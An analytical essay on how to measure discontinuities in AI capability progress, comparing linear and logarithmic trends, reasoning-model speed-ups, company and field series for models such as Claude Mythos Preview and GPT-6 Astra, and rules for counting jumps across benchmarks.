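The logarithmic default has an extra problem on the index, because percentage growth is meaningful only on a scale with a meaningful zero. The index's zero is arbitrary. Epoch AI first gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7, then changed the scale so that it scored 150. On the present scale, a logarithmic trend from GPT-4 makes o1-preview 1.6 years early. Subtracting 120 from every score would cut that result to 1.0 years but leave the linear result at 1.7. A linear trend in points is therefore the better choice for this index.

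### Is there a right axis?

In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis argues that no correct axis exists. To say how much better one model is than another, we need a unit that stands for the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale, as a degree Celsius does for heat. Benchmarks only rank models. If one student gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, but nobody would call her 50% better. Even a perfect scale for answering test questions wouldn't show how that skill relates to mathematical ability.

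This objection also applies to the index. It uses an S-shaped curve to convert scores into capability, so a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. Those sizes depend on the curve Epoch AI chose. Epoch AI also assumes that the curve has the same basic shape on every benchmark. Lewis points out that without this assumption, the data would determine only the order of the models, not the sizes of the gaps between them.

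Time horizons have a real zero and a familiar unit, but the number of years still depends heavily on whether the axis is linear or logarithmic. Lewis gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 one of 719. If capability is proportional to minutes, that upgrade was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis finds this absurd and thinks the logarithm is closer to the truth, partly because the time people need for a task seems to grow exponentially with its difficulty. Starting from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes and ignoring any models between the two Opus releases, we calculate that Opus 4.6 was 3.8 years early on the linear axis and four months early on the logarithmic one.

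Several points weigh against Lewis's conclusion, and he concedes some of them himself. Replacing the index's S-curve with a clipped straight line fits the published scores about equally well and barely changes the overall picture. People can also rank some gaps without any scale, which rules out the most extreme distortions of an axis. For example, almost everyone would agree that the United States is further from North Korea than from Iceland in how democratic it is. Early thermometers had a similar problem because mercury and alcohol expand at slightly different rates, and physicists eventually found a better scale by improving theory and instruments together. One reader replied that even temperature depends on purpose, because cooling something by one degree is far harder near absolute zero than at room temperature.

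These replies help more with long trends than with single jumps. Lewis says the choice of curve mostly affects the fine structure of the index, such as the gap between two particular models, and a discontinuity is a gap of this kind.

A better defence of the years-of-progress measure is that it needs only a forecast, not a natural unit of capability. Someone who expects log-odds to rise steadily is predicting dates, and those predictions can turn out right or wrong whether or not log-odds measure intelligence. It is reasonable to prefer the axis on which past records lie closest to a straight line, but only when there are enough records to tell the candidate axes apart. AI benchmarks often have only two or three records, and nearly every axis fits so few.

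### The *Great Eastern* on four curves

Even with a long record, the answer may depend on the assumed curve. AI Impacts compared the *Great Eastern* with more than two centuries of records for the Royal Navy's largest warships. Their tonnage rose from 1,522 in 1637 to 3,853 in 1855. Three years later, the *Great Eastern* measured 22,990. The table shows the results of fitting four curves through the same two end points. We calculated the first and third results ourselves.

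| What changes by a steady amount each year | The *Great Eastern*'s discontinuity |
|---|---|
| Tonnage | about 1,790 years |
| Logarithm of tonnage | 416 |
| 1 / tonnage | about 115 |
| 1 / tonnage³ | 11 |

The last two curves are hyperbolas. As ships grow, 1/tonnage³ falls towards zero, and when it reaches zero the predicted ship is infinitely large. AI Impacts found that 1/tonnage³ had fallen in a fairly straight line, so the hyperbola described the warships well. Their tonnage contained eleven discontinuities of at least ten years when measured against a linear or exponential trend, but none when measured against the hyperbola.

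The hyperbola also caps the answer because it reaches infinite size around 1869. Even an infinitely large ship launched in 1858 would have a result only about 25 days higher than the *Great Eastern*'s.

Later ship sizes count against the hyperbola as a forecast. It implied ships of unlimited size around 1869, but the largest warship in AI Impacts' data for 1876 was still less than half the *Great Eastern*'s tonnage. Sempere, in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, found that other ships took 41 years to exceed the *Great Eastern* in length and 55 years to exceed it in passenger capacity.

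The advantage of catch-up time is that it depends only on order, so stretching the axis can't change it. By this measure, o1-preview was about five months ahead of non-reasoning models, because Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash matched it in February 2025. The drawbacks are that catch-up time can't be known on release day and that it depends on what competitors do afterwards. The *Great Eastern* lost money, so other shipbuilders had little reason to match it, whereas competitors have a strong reason to match a successful model quickly.

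### Reporting a range

Since no single rate or curve is clearly right, a researcher should report the range of answers and say what produces it. This takes four steps:

1. Fix the edition of the data, the series of records and their dates, and combine releases that are only days or weeks apart.
2. List the earlier stretches that could reasonably supply the prior rate, using only data available before the release.
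3. Choose the curves that those data had not already ruled out, and calculate the discontinuity for each combination of rate and curve.
4. Repeat the calculation with the error bars on the scores, and report the lowest and highest results.

The jump is robust only if the whole range of estimates is above the threshold. This rule is stricter than the practice of AI Impacts, which leaves the decision to a researcher's judgement, but it lets readers see which assumption a conclusion depends on.

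The third step requires care in choosing curves, because a steep enough curve can make any record look late. If 1/tonnage⁵ had fallen steadily, infinitely large ships would have been due in 1857. People in 1858 already knew this hadn't happened, so the curve doesn't belong in the range. Epoch AI compared eight curves when it tested whether AI progress had sped up, which is better than picking one.

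By this rule, the *Great Eastern* is robust at ten years, since all four curves give 11 years or more. It isn't robust at a hundred years, although AI Impacts counts it as a large robust discontinuity. GPT-2 on Penn Treebank isn't robust even at one year, since its results ranged from 0.3 to 15.4 years. o1-preview isn't robust at one year either, since it was between 0.3 and 1.7 years early based on the central scores and the two rates available beforehand. With the error bars included, that range extends down to zero.

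The rule will miss some real jumps. When a benchmark has three noisy records, so many rates and curves fit them that almost no new score could clear the threshold under all of them, however large the advance behind it.

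## Did reasoning models bring a jump or a faster trend?

Reasoning models probably brought both a jump and a faster trend. On the ECI, Epoch AI's fitted lines place them about 5 points above non-reasoning models in September 2024, equal to nine months of progress at the earlier pace. Since then, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, up from 6 before. The size of the jump hardly depends on which earlier models we use for comparison, but the size of the speed-up does, because non-reasoning models had already started improving faster in early 2024.

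### Why the two look alike at first

A jump raises the record once without changing the yearly rate, while a faster trend raises the rate. Suppose the record on an invented index has been rising by 5 points a year and now stands at 100. The table shows two possible futures, with each record measured against the old rate.

| Years from now | Jump of 10 points, then the old rate | Faster trend of 15 points a year |
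|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 (2 years early) | 115 (2 years early) |
| 2 | 120 (on time) | 130 (2 years early) |
| 3 | 125 (on time) | 145 (2 years early) |

After one year, nobody can tell which future has begun. Only the second record separates them.

Records on a faster trend also look less early when they come more often. If the new rate is k times the old one and records arrive t years apart, each is (k − 1) × t years early by the old rate. With monthly records, each one on the invented faster trend would be only two months early, while the 10-point jump would still be worth two years. Reasoning models set a new ECI record every 53 days on average. At 2.2 times the old pace, each record would be about nine weeks early, so a larger lead suggests that something besides the faster pace contributed.

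### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several explanations by how well they predicted later models. It used four metrics:

- the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5;
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon, from the 2026 tasks;
- a mathematics index that combines FrontierMath, practice problems in the style of the AIME and other tests;
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark on which models write working code.

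The study fitted eight curves to each metric. In the formulas, y is the score, t is the time in years since the first observation, and the fitting program chooses the values of the other letters.

| Curve | Formula or description |
|---|---|
| Single straight line | y = a + bt |
| Reasoning split | one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest |
| Line with an optional bend | the program adds one bend if the data justify it |
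| Slowly accelerating line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) |

Only the split allows the level to rise abruptly. The other curves can represent a jump only as a period of fast growth.

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI tested each curve on data that had not been used to fit it. For the ECI, it first fitted the curves to models released up to June 2024 and measured how far the forecasts missed later ones. It then added the next observation, refitted the curves and tested them again. The main comparison used errors over the following six months. Epoch AI also repeated the analysis with different ways of choosing and spacing the models, and checked whether removing a few data points would change which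 curve forecast best.

Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models showed a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several accelerating curves also did well on individual metrics, so the precise growth rate remains uncertain, and the evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence for any particular curve.

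The split also relied partly on hindsight. It was clear in September 2024 that o1-preview was a new kind of model, but a separate line for such models can't predict anything until there are at least two of them. The test supports the split as a description of what followed, but it doesn't show that anyone could have forecast the jump.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because the benchmark allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. But the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace could easily go undetected.

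The three metrics that did speed up focus heavily on mathematics and programming. Developers have targeted both fields, and computers can check the answers, which suits reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful answers). Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks where correctness is harder to check. The study's result is good evidence that progress sped up in mathematics and programming, but weaker evidence that language models improved faster in general.

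### When did the ECI speed up?

Epoch AI's earlier study of the ECI dated the speed-up to April 2024, five months before o1-preview. It estimated that scores rose 8.3 points a year before the change and 15.5 after. The 90% intervals were 6 to 11 and 13 to 18, and the speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 times. The interval for the date ran from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, ending more than three weeks before the first reasoning models were released.

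That study required its two lines to meet at the break, so it could not represent a jump. If the record jumps and also starts climbing faster, two lines that have to meet will tend to meet before the jump. The timing of the break is therefore weaker evidence than it looks against the idea that reasoning models caused the change.

We can use the later edition of the index to check how large this effect could be. On 12 September 2024, Epoch AI's line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and its line for other models was at 132.6. If we extend the reasoning line backwards, the two cross in early February 2024. A jump and a faster trend that both began in September could therefore produce an estimated break several months earlier.

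Even so, the individual scores show that non-reasoning models began improving faster before reasoning models arrived. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to GPT-4.5 a year later, the best non-reasoning models improved by about 11 points a year. Epoch AI's lower figure of 6 points a year includes the long pause after GPT-4. The table shows our calculations with and without that pause.

| Non-reasoning models used for comparison | Their pace, points a year | Jump in September 2024 | Pace of reasoning models compared with theirs |
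|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 6.4 | 4.7 points, or 9 months | 2.2 times |
| Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5 | 10.8 | 4.9 points, or 5 to 6 months | 1.3 times |

The jump in points is almost the same in both rows, but leaving out the pause removes most of the change in the rate of improvement. It is hard to say which comparison is fairer. The pause was part of the record, but the faster rate then held for nine frontier models in a row, too many to dismiss as a brief recovery.

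The label "reasoning model" may also leave out part of the explanation. Epoch AI points out that within a few months developers used more reinforcement learning after the main training, spent more computation on each answer and trained models to write out their reasoning. A model without long reasoning could still have benefited from some of these changes. Because the changes came so close together, we can't tell from their timing which mattered most.

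If the first row is right, the steeper slope soon contributed more to the gain than the jump did. By June 2026, the reasoning line was about 18 points above the extended line for other models, a lead of 2.8 years at the old pace. The jump accounted for less than 5 of those points, and the steeper slope for the rest.

### METR's doubling times

The usual measure of pace for time horizons is the doubling time. The first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) put it at about seven months since 2019 and noted that the trend might have accelerated in 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compared the original tasks with a larger set.

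| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The first figure in the last column uses the old results for pre-2023 models. It also averages the slow early years with the fast recent ones, so comparing it with 89 days understates the change. From GPT-2 to GPT-3.5, horizons doubled every nine and a half months, less than a third of the pace since 2024.

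METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) later reported a correction that lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier ones. A cut of that size would lengthen the 89-day doubling time by only a few days. The choice of tasks matters more, because the larger task set shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. Dror Poleg's chart of METR's results through April 2026 shows doubling times of about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023.

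These figures show a faster trend, but METR's original results don't show a clear jump when reasoning models arrived. In the data that Epoch AI used for its earlier study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a horizon of 19 minutes in June 2024, and o1-preview had a horizon of 22 minutes in September. That was about five weeks later than expected if horizons doubled every 196 days. An updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wasn't a reasoning model, reached 30 minutes in October.

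However, the uncertainty is too large to rule out a jump. The interval for o1-preview's time horizon ran from 12 to 41 minutes. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the results show a trend over several years but are too noisy for shorter periods. In a note published by METR (2026), one of the time-horizon study's main authors said that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

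### Could the faster trend be temporary?

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted METR's horizons with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises quickly and then levels off:

horizon = γ × σ(δ₁ × release date + δ₂)

Here γ is the ceiling, and the two δs set the steepness and timing of the S-curve σ. Their best fit put the steepest point at 6 June 2025, which had already passed, so growth should have been slowing. They presented this fit to show that the same data could support a plateau as well as continued exponential growth, not as a firm forecast.

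When Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, the sigmoid had a much smaller error than METR's exponential. They acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, because they fitted the sigmoid to minimise that error, while METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon. They also judged both curves on the data used to fit them. Measuring in minutes gives most of the weight to the newest models, which have the longest horizons.

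Later results count against the simple sigmoid. A sigmoid is halfway to its ceiling at its steepest point. On METR's original tasks, o3 had a horizon of 91 minutes in April 2025 and xAI's Grok 4 had one of 110 minutes in July, so the ceiling should be a little over 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in their data, already had an estimated horizon of 289 minutes. The uncertainty was wide, but Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026 makes a ceiling near 200 minutes very hard to defend.

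Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which reasoning multiplies a language model's underlying ability, and each follows its own S-curve. In their model, underlying ability grows fastest in November 2024 and reasoning ability in June 2026. Progress then slows once the gains from reasoning run out, unless developers find another breakthrough.

This possibility makes a jump hard to distinguish from a faster trend. If the invented index rises by 15 points a year for three years and then returns to 5, it stays 30 points above its old path, just as it would after a jump worth six years of progress at the old rate. Until the fast period ends, nobody can know whether it is a lasting change of pace or a jump spread over several years.

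### Jumps that began a new trend

Jumps and changes of pace often came together in the technologies that AI Impacts studied. In 1987, a superconductor was 140 years ahead of the trend, and progress sped up from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year. In 1956, the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft was 19 years ahead of the trend in flight speed, and the average yearly gain rose from 16 to 129 miles an hour. Grace considers the change in growth rate the more basic event in many such cases, and the discontinuity its first sign.

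Part of this connection is arithmetic. Where the new rate is 14 times the old one, as with superconductors, a record set a year after the last one will look 13 years early even without a separate jump. On the ECI, where the pace roughly doubled at most, records would have to be about eight years apart for the faster trend alone to produce a ten-year discontinuity. AI Impacts' examples are a good reason to look for a change of pace after a jump, but they don't show that the change will last. The Pyramid of Djoser was the first of five record-breaking pyramids built in about a century, before the long standstill in building heights.

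AI Impacts waits for a third fast record before adopting a new rate, which guards against extrapolating from a single jump. On the ECI, o1-mini was 2.0 years early at the earlier rate of 3.0 points a year, and o1, released three months later, was 1.7 years early. Someone who had adopted a new rate after o1-mini alone would have expected gains of 29 points a year. If we kept the old rate, the discontinuities would add up to 8.9 years by Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but most of that total would come from counting the same speedup repeatedly.

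The third record, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, came in March 2025, four months earlier than expected at the old rate but two and a half months later than expected at the new rate of 26 points a year. The new rate was too high because it included the jump as well as the change of pace. The first two steps were also not independent, since o1-mini and o1 belonged to the same family of models.

Leaving out both steps gives a better estimate of the new pace. From o1 to Claude Fable 5, the record rose by 13.4 points a year. If reasoning models had brought only a jump, the rate should have fallen back to that of ordinary models, which was 6.4 points a year including the pause after GPT-4 and 10.8 excluding it.

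## Does a jump in one company's models count as a jump for the field?

A jump in one company's models doesn't necessarily count as a jump for the field, because a company that was behind may just be catching up. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, was about five months ahead of the trend for Anthropic's own models but only one to two months ahead of the trend for the best models from any company. In cybersecurity, one estimate of its lead over the whole field is seven months, and another is less than one month.

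### Two series for one model

A field series takes the best score from any company at each date, while a company series takes only one developer's records. The formula is the same for both, but the record to beat is different.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, shows how much this matters. Epoch AI gives it 162.48 points on the public ECI. The best earlier Claude model on that index was Opus 4.8, which scored 157.73 twelve days before. Claude records had risen by 13.9 points a year since Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, so we calculate:

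discontinuity = (162.48 − 157.73) / 13.9 − 0.03 = 0.31 years, or nearly four months

In the field series, where GPT-5.5 Pro held the record, Fable 5 was four weeks late. Opus 4.8 had been 4 points behind the field, and most of Fable 5's gain closed that gap.

A company series helps show whether one developer's research has sped up. A planner who wants to know when an ability will exist anywhere needs the field series. Neither series directly measures one company's lead over its rivals, which is what matters to someone worried that a single developer will gain a decisive advantage.

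### Mythos Preview on Anthropic's index

Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected partners, mostly for defensive security work, so Epoch AI's public table has no score for it. In the system card, the report that accompanies a new model, Anthropic used its own version of the ECI, which combined Epoch AI's public data with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models and tests link the two sets of data, so Anthropic warns that its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

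Analysts have drawn at least four figures from this index. Anthropic's later system card for Claude Opus 4.7 placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a line through the earlier Claude records. That line rose by 13.6 points a year, so the gap equals 5.1 months of progress at that rate. *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis from May 2026, put the gap at five to seven months. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimated that the model represented about six months of progress in two months. An analysis on an online forum estimated 8.6 months of progress in the same two months.

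The last two figures count all the progress since Claude Opus 4.6 in February, so the table subtracts the two months that had passed.

| Calculation | Measured from | Mythos Preview's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's line for Claude models | Trend line | 5.1 months |
| *How good is Mythos?* | Trend line | 5 to 7 |
| Todd | Last Claude record | 4 |
| Forum analysis | Last Claude record | 6.6 |

The forum figure is the least reliable. Anthropic had fitted two straight lines to its records, one for the earlier models and one for the later ones, and divided the second slope by the first. The ratio was 1.86 if the second line started at Opus 4.5 and about 4.3 if it started at Opus 4.6. The forum analyst multiplied the higher ratio by the two months since Opus 4.6.

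But a ratio of slopes depends heavily on the time between releases. Announcing the same model a month later would have reduced the steeper slope by a third, but the discontinuity, measured in months of prior progress, by only one month. The steeper slope of 67.4 points a year also implies a gain of 11 points in two months, but the analyst read about 8 points from Anthropic's chart and noted the mismatch. At the earlier rate of 15.7 points a year, 8 points is six months of progress, which agrees with Todd's figure.

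All four figures share the index's weaknesses. Anthropic found that most of its benchmarks were too easy to measure Mythos Preview precisely. It considered the choice of benchmarks its greatest source of uncertainty, because another reasonable set could have made the model look stronger or weaker.

### Mythos Preview on the public index

The author Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores to the public scale and compared Mythos Preview with models from OpenAI and Google. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *Claude Mythos #3*, Mythos Preview still broke the trend for Claude models but not for the field. Claude had gone from well behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead of them.

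Naam's conversion put Mythos Preview at about 161 points. It used the same underlying scores as Anthropic's chart, so it tests the choice of series but isn't an independent check of the model's ability. Todd had also heard that Anthropic tied its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which would make 161 slightly too high. The two versions are 4.3 points apart on the public index, so such a mistake could matter.

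*How good is Mythos?* provides a more independent check, using Epoch AI's public code and Anthropic's published benchmark scores. The result was 160.35, about one month ahead of the field's trend, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. Replacing SWE-bench Verified, a flawed programming benchmark, with the newer SWE-bench Pro and adding a few other tests raised the score to 161.5 and the lead to two months. This second estimate mixes methods, because the other models were still scored on the original benchmarks.

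We can use the converted score of 161 to separate the effect of the scale from that of the series. On the public index, Claude records rose by 14.7 points a year up to Opus 4.6, and the field's records rose by 13.1 points a year from o1 to GPT-5.4 Pro.

| Series | Scale | Measured from | Mythos Preview's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models | Anthropic's | Trend line | 5.1 months |
| Claude models | Anthropic's | Last record | about 4 |
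| Claude models | Public | Last record | 2.9 |
| Any company | Public | Last record | 1.2 |
| Any company | Public | Trend line | 1.3 |

Changing the scale removes about one month of the lead, and changing the series removes nearly two more. It isn't clear why the scales differ, but Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index includes more programming and other multi-step tasks, while the public index depends more on mathematics at the top end. If so, Mythos Preview's lead was larger on the kind of work that Anthropic's index emphasises.

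Analysts disagree about which series to use. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, questioned whether Naam's comparison meant much. Mowshowitz thought it did, but that new Claude models should still be compared with earlier ones. In his view, the public index had underrated earlier Claude models because of particular weaknesses, which Mythos Preview probably shared. He thought that if Mythos Preview caught up with OpenAI's models despite those weaknesses, people should expect more of later Claude models.

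This is a good reason to use the company series when forecasting Anthropic's next model. It could also mean that the field series understates the jump, since Mythos Preview would be better than its public score suggests. But nobody has measured this handicap, and correcting for it would require better benchmarks, not a different series.

Any lead Mythos Preview had on the public index was brief. Sixteen days after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.71, slightly above all three estimates for Mythos Preview. The lead also depends on treating the announcement as the release. *How good is Mythos?* points out that it dated the other models by when they became generally available. Dating Mythos Preview by when its scores were published is right for the record, but it makes the comparison with the other models somewhat unfair. If Mythos Preview were dated by general availability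 too, each month of delay after the announcement would take a month off its lead over the trend line.

Results on single benchmarks varied more. *How good is Mythos?* put the model ten months ahead on SWE-bench Verified, three on SWE-bench Pro and 1.2 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. The ten-month figure is suspect because scores had barely moved for nearly a year, which made the earlier trend very slow. OpenAI had also found faults in at least 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified's problems, so a model that failed every faulty problem could score at most 83.6%. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it passed more than half of the faulty ones. It may have memorised some solutions, although Anthropic argued that memorisation was not the main reason for its gains.

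### Was there a jump in cybersecurity?

A field series can also cover one kind of ability. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. A month earlier, *How good is Mythos?* had pooled its own cybersecurity estimates and placed Mythos Preview 0.75 months ahead and GPT-5.5 1.36 months ahead.

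Both analyses compared models from several companies, so catching up doesn't explain this disagreement. Part of it comes from which version of Mythos Preview was tested. Some evaluators had tested an early version, which was very close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a stronger version in April. When *How good is Mythos?* appeared, no model had completed the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated attack on a network, but the April version later completed it in three of ten attempts. Epoch AI couldn't include that result in its index because the institute had not published an average score.

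On CyberGym, where a model must write code that triggers a known flaw, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. *How good is Mythos?* treated the benchmark as unsaturated and the near-tie as its strongest evidence against a large jump. Epoch AI suspected that CyberGym was effectively saturated, which would hide a larger lead. Some of the benchmark's descriptions of flaws were too vague, and a model could crash the program through a different flaw and get no credit.

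Newer tests left more room for models to score higher. ExploitBench and ExploitGym measure how far a model can turn known flaws in real software into working attacks, and both contributed a lot to Epoch AI's result. The method of combining the tests also mattered. *How good is Mythos?* took the median lead across benchmarks, which barely moves when a model is far ahead on only a few. Epoch AI fitted all the scores together and allowed for differences in difficulty between tests.

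Epoch AI's figure is the better estimate for the April version, though its interval is wide and several of the scores came from the companies themselves. It also mainly measures attacks on known flaws, and there was no unsaturated benchmark for finding unknown flaws in source code. Across 21 organisations Epoch AI tracked, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had promised partners up to $100 million in credits for its models, so the increase may reflect more searching as well as a better model. When the maintainers of curl, which is heavily checked software, used Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

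A seven-month jump in one domain is compatible with a lead of one or two months in general ability, because a general index averages over many kinds of task. The domain series is more relevant than the general one to someone defending computer networks.

### Opus 4.7 and the models after it

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April, nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, and conceded that Opus 4.7 was the weaker model (Axios, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*, 2026). On Anthropic's index, Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the earlier trend line for Claude models. That difference equals less than a month of progress and is within the margin of error.

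This shows that whatever put Mythos Preview so far above the line had not yet improved Anthropic's other models by the same amount. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz took this as support for his view that Mythos Preview was ahead because Anthropic had learned to make good use of a larger model, and had probably waited longer than usual before evaluating Mythos Preview. Todd also thought an unusually large training run was one of the more likely explanations. He noted that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times the size. If a larger model explains the jump, Anthropic may not be able to repeat it soon.

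However, we can't tell from Opus 4.7 whether Anthropic's best models were on a faster trend, because it was below the company's record and so added no new point to that series. It also came too soon to show whether Mythos Preview was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had already argued that the earlier bend in its trend did not come from AI assistance. Staff attributed the identifiable gains to human research, but the company kept the details secret. In a survey, staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that this would make overall progress less than twice as fast, partly because testing new ideas still takes large amounts of computing power.

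The next model used to test for a faster trend had to set a new record among Claude models. Opus 4.8, released in May, did not qualify, because Anthropic (2026) judged that it did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. The June model, which Anthropic released in two configurations, did qualify. Fable 5 is for general use, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, is for trusted partners.

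Fable 5's public score was 1.0 to 2.1 points above the estimates for Mythos Preview two months earlier. That is 6 to 12 points a year, compared with 14 for the field and the 67 implied by Anthropic's steepest line. The scores are too uncertain to establish a slowdown, but they show no sign that the pace of early 2026 continued. In July, Anthropic released Opus 5, which its *System Card* (2026) describes as no more capable overall than Fable 5. So far, the evidence fits a single jump in Anthropic's series better than a lasting change of pace.

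### GPT-6 Astra on the public index

Epoch AI gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to roll out on 3 September 2026, an ECI score of 167. If Fable 5 was the last record, Astra gained 4.5 points in 86 days. The record had been rising by 13.4 points a year since o1:

discontinuity = (167 − 162.48) / 13.4 − 0.24 = 0.10 years, or about five weeks

Rounding in the published score alone means the lead could be anywhere from three to seven weeks. Astra also scored 1.7 points above Epoch AI's line for reasoning models, which put it six weeks ahead of the line. The line's 90% prediction interval for that date was 162.0 to 170.8, so the score was well within the expected range. These leads are shorter than Astra's three-month lead on the comparable version of ARC-AGI-3.

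Astra was almost exactly on trend for OpenAI. The company's previous record was GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.71 in April, and its records had been rising by 14.1 points a year since o1. Compared with the whole field, Astra made a large gain in a short time, because Fable 5 had raised the field's record by less than a point in June. Astra's jump is therefore larger in the field series than in the company series, while the opposite was true of Mythos Preview.

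On 1 September, two days before Astra's release, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic described their overall cybersecurity abilities as the strongest of any models it had released. Astra's lead over the field therefore depends on Fable 5.1's ECI score. The table shows that lead for different assumed scores, keeping the prior rate at 13.4 points a year.

| Assumed score for Fable 5.1 | Astra's discontinuity |
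|---|---|
| 162.48 or less (not a record) | 1.2 months |
| 163 | 3.5 months |
| 165 | 1.7 months |
| 166 | 0.8 months |
| 167 | 2 days late |

A slight improvement by Fable 5.1 would nearly triple Astra's lead, because it would reset the date of the last record without raising the score much. Treating the two releases as one record avoids this. Astra had the better score, so in September the field was about five weeks early, whatever Fable 5.1 scored.

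Models released since then, such as Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2, are compared with a higher point on the line. Extended past Epoch AI's data, the line reaches Astra's score of 167 in mid-October and 168.3 by 19 November. The prediction interval for 19 November extends up to 174.4, so a model released that day with the score the line reaches five months later would still be within the interval.

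## How many metrics must jump before a release counts as a discontinuity?

A jump on one metric is enough to call a release a discontinuity on that metric. A claim about the release as a whole also depends on how many metrics researchers checked, because one of fifty benchmarks can easily jump by chance. Researchers haven't agreed on how many metrics must jump, but there are four plausible rules.

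### Four rules for counting

The most lenient rule requires a jump on only one metric that matters. AI Impacts applies this rule to past technologies, counting ten events as large because each had a large, robust jump on at least one interesting metric. In the exchange about GPT-3, Daniel Kokotajlo proposed something similar for AI. He argued that no single task determines whether a model is a discontinuity, so a model that is on trend in perplexity could still be a discontinuity in common sense or writing code.

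Nuclear weapons are the best argument for Kokotajlo's rule. They were about 7,000 years ahead in energy for a given weight, but a rule that looked only at cost would probably have missed them. AI Impacts found no clear progress in explosive power per dollar, though its evidence on cost was weak. The rule's weakness is that people can always think of another significant dimension after a release, so it works much better if they list the dimensions beforehand.

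Another rule is that the jump must appear on the field's standard measure. Rohin Shah took roughly this approach when he judged GPT-3 by typical language-model metrics such as perplexity. A standard measure has a long record, and nobody can choose it to suit a particular model. But it may leave out the abilities people care about, as Gwern Branwen argued about perplexity, and it may not stay standard for long. Judging GPT-4 required MMLU and time horizons, and by 2026 the ECI was a more natural choice.

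A stricter rule fixes a list of metrics in advance and requires a certain share of them to jump. This stops anyone from picking a favourable metric afterwards, and lets us estimate how often a release would meet the rule by chance. However, a fixed list can't include abilities that nobody thought to test, and a large jump confined to one field would fall short of the required share. The rule also has to count jumps rather than records, because a record can be only slightly ahead of the earlier trend. GPT-2 set records on seven of eight datasets, but on one of them it was only about four months ahead of that trend.

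The last option is to replace the count with a combined index such as the ECI, which uses all the scores at once and gives a single answer with an error range. But the answer depends on which benchmarks go into the index, and the index can hide a jump in one domain.

### Why the number of metrics matters

In the trends that AI Impacts studied, on average 1.4% of new data points were robust jumps of at least a hundred years. If a release adds one data point to each of n independent metrics, the chance of at least one such jump is:

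P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − 0.014)ⁿ

The table also shows the result at 4.9%, the average for trends with at least one such jump.

| Metrics examined | Chance of at least one jump at 1.4% | At 4.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 13% | 39% |
| 19 | 24% | 62% |
| 50 | 51% | 92% |

With fifty metrics, a release has about a 50% chance of at least one large robust jump, even if nothing about it is unusual. The per-metric rates behind this estimate are probably too high for ordinary technologies, but even at 0.5% per metric, the chance would be 22%.

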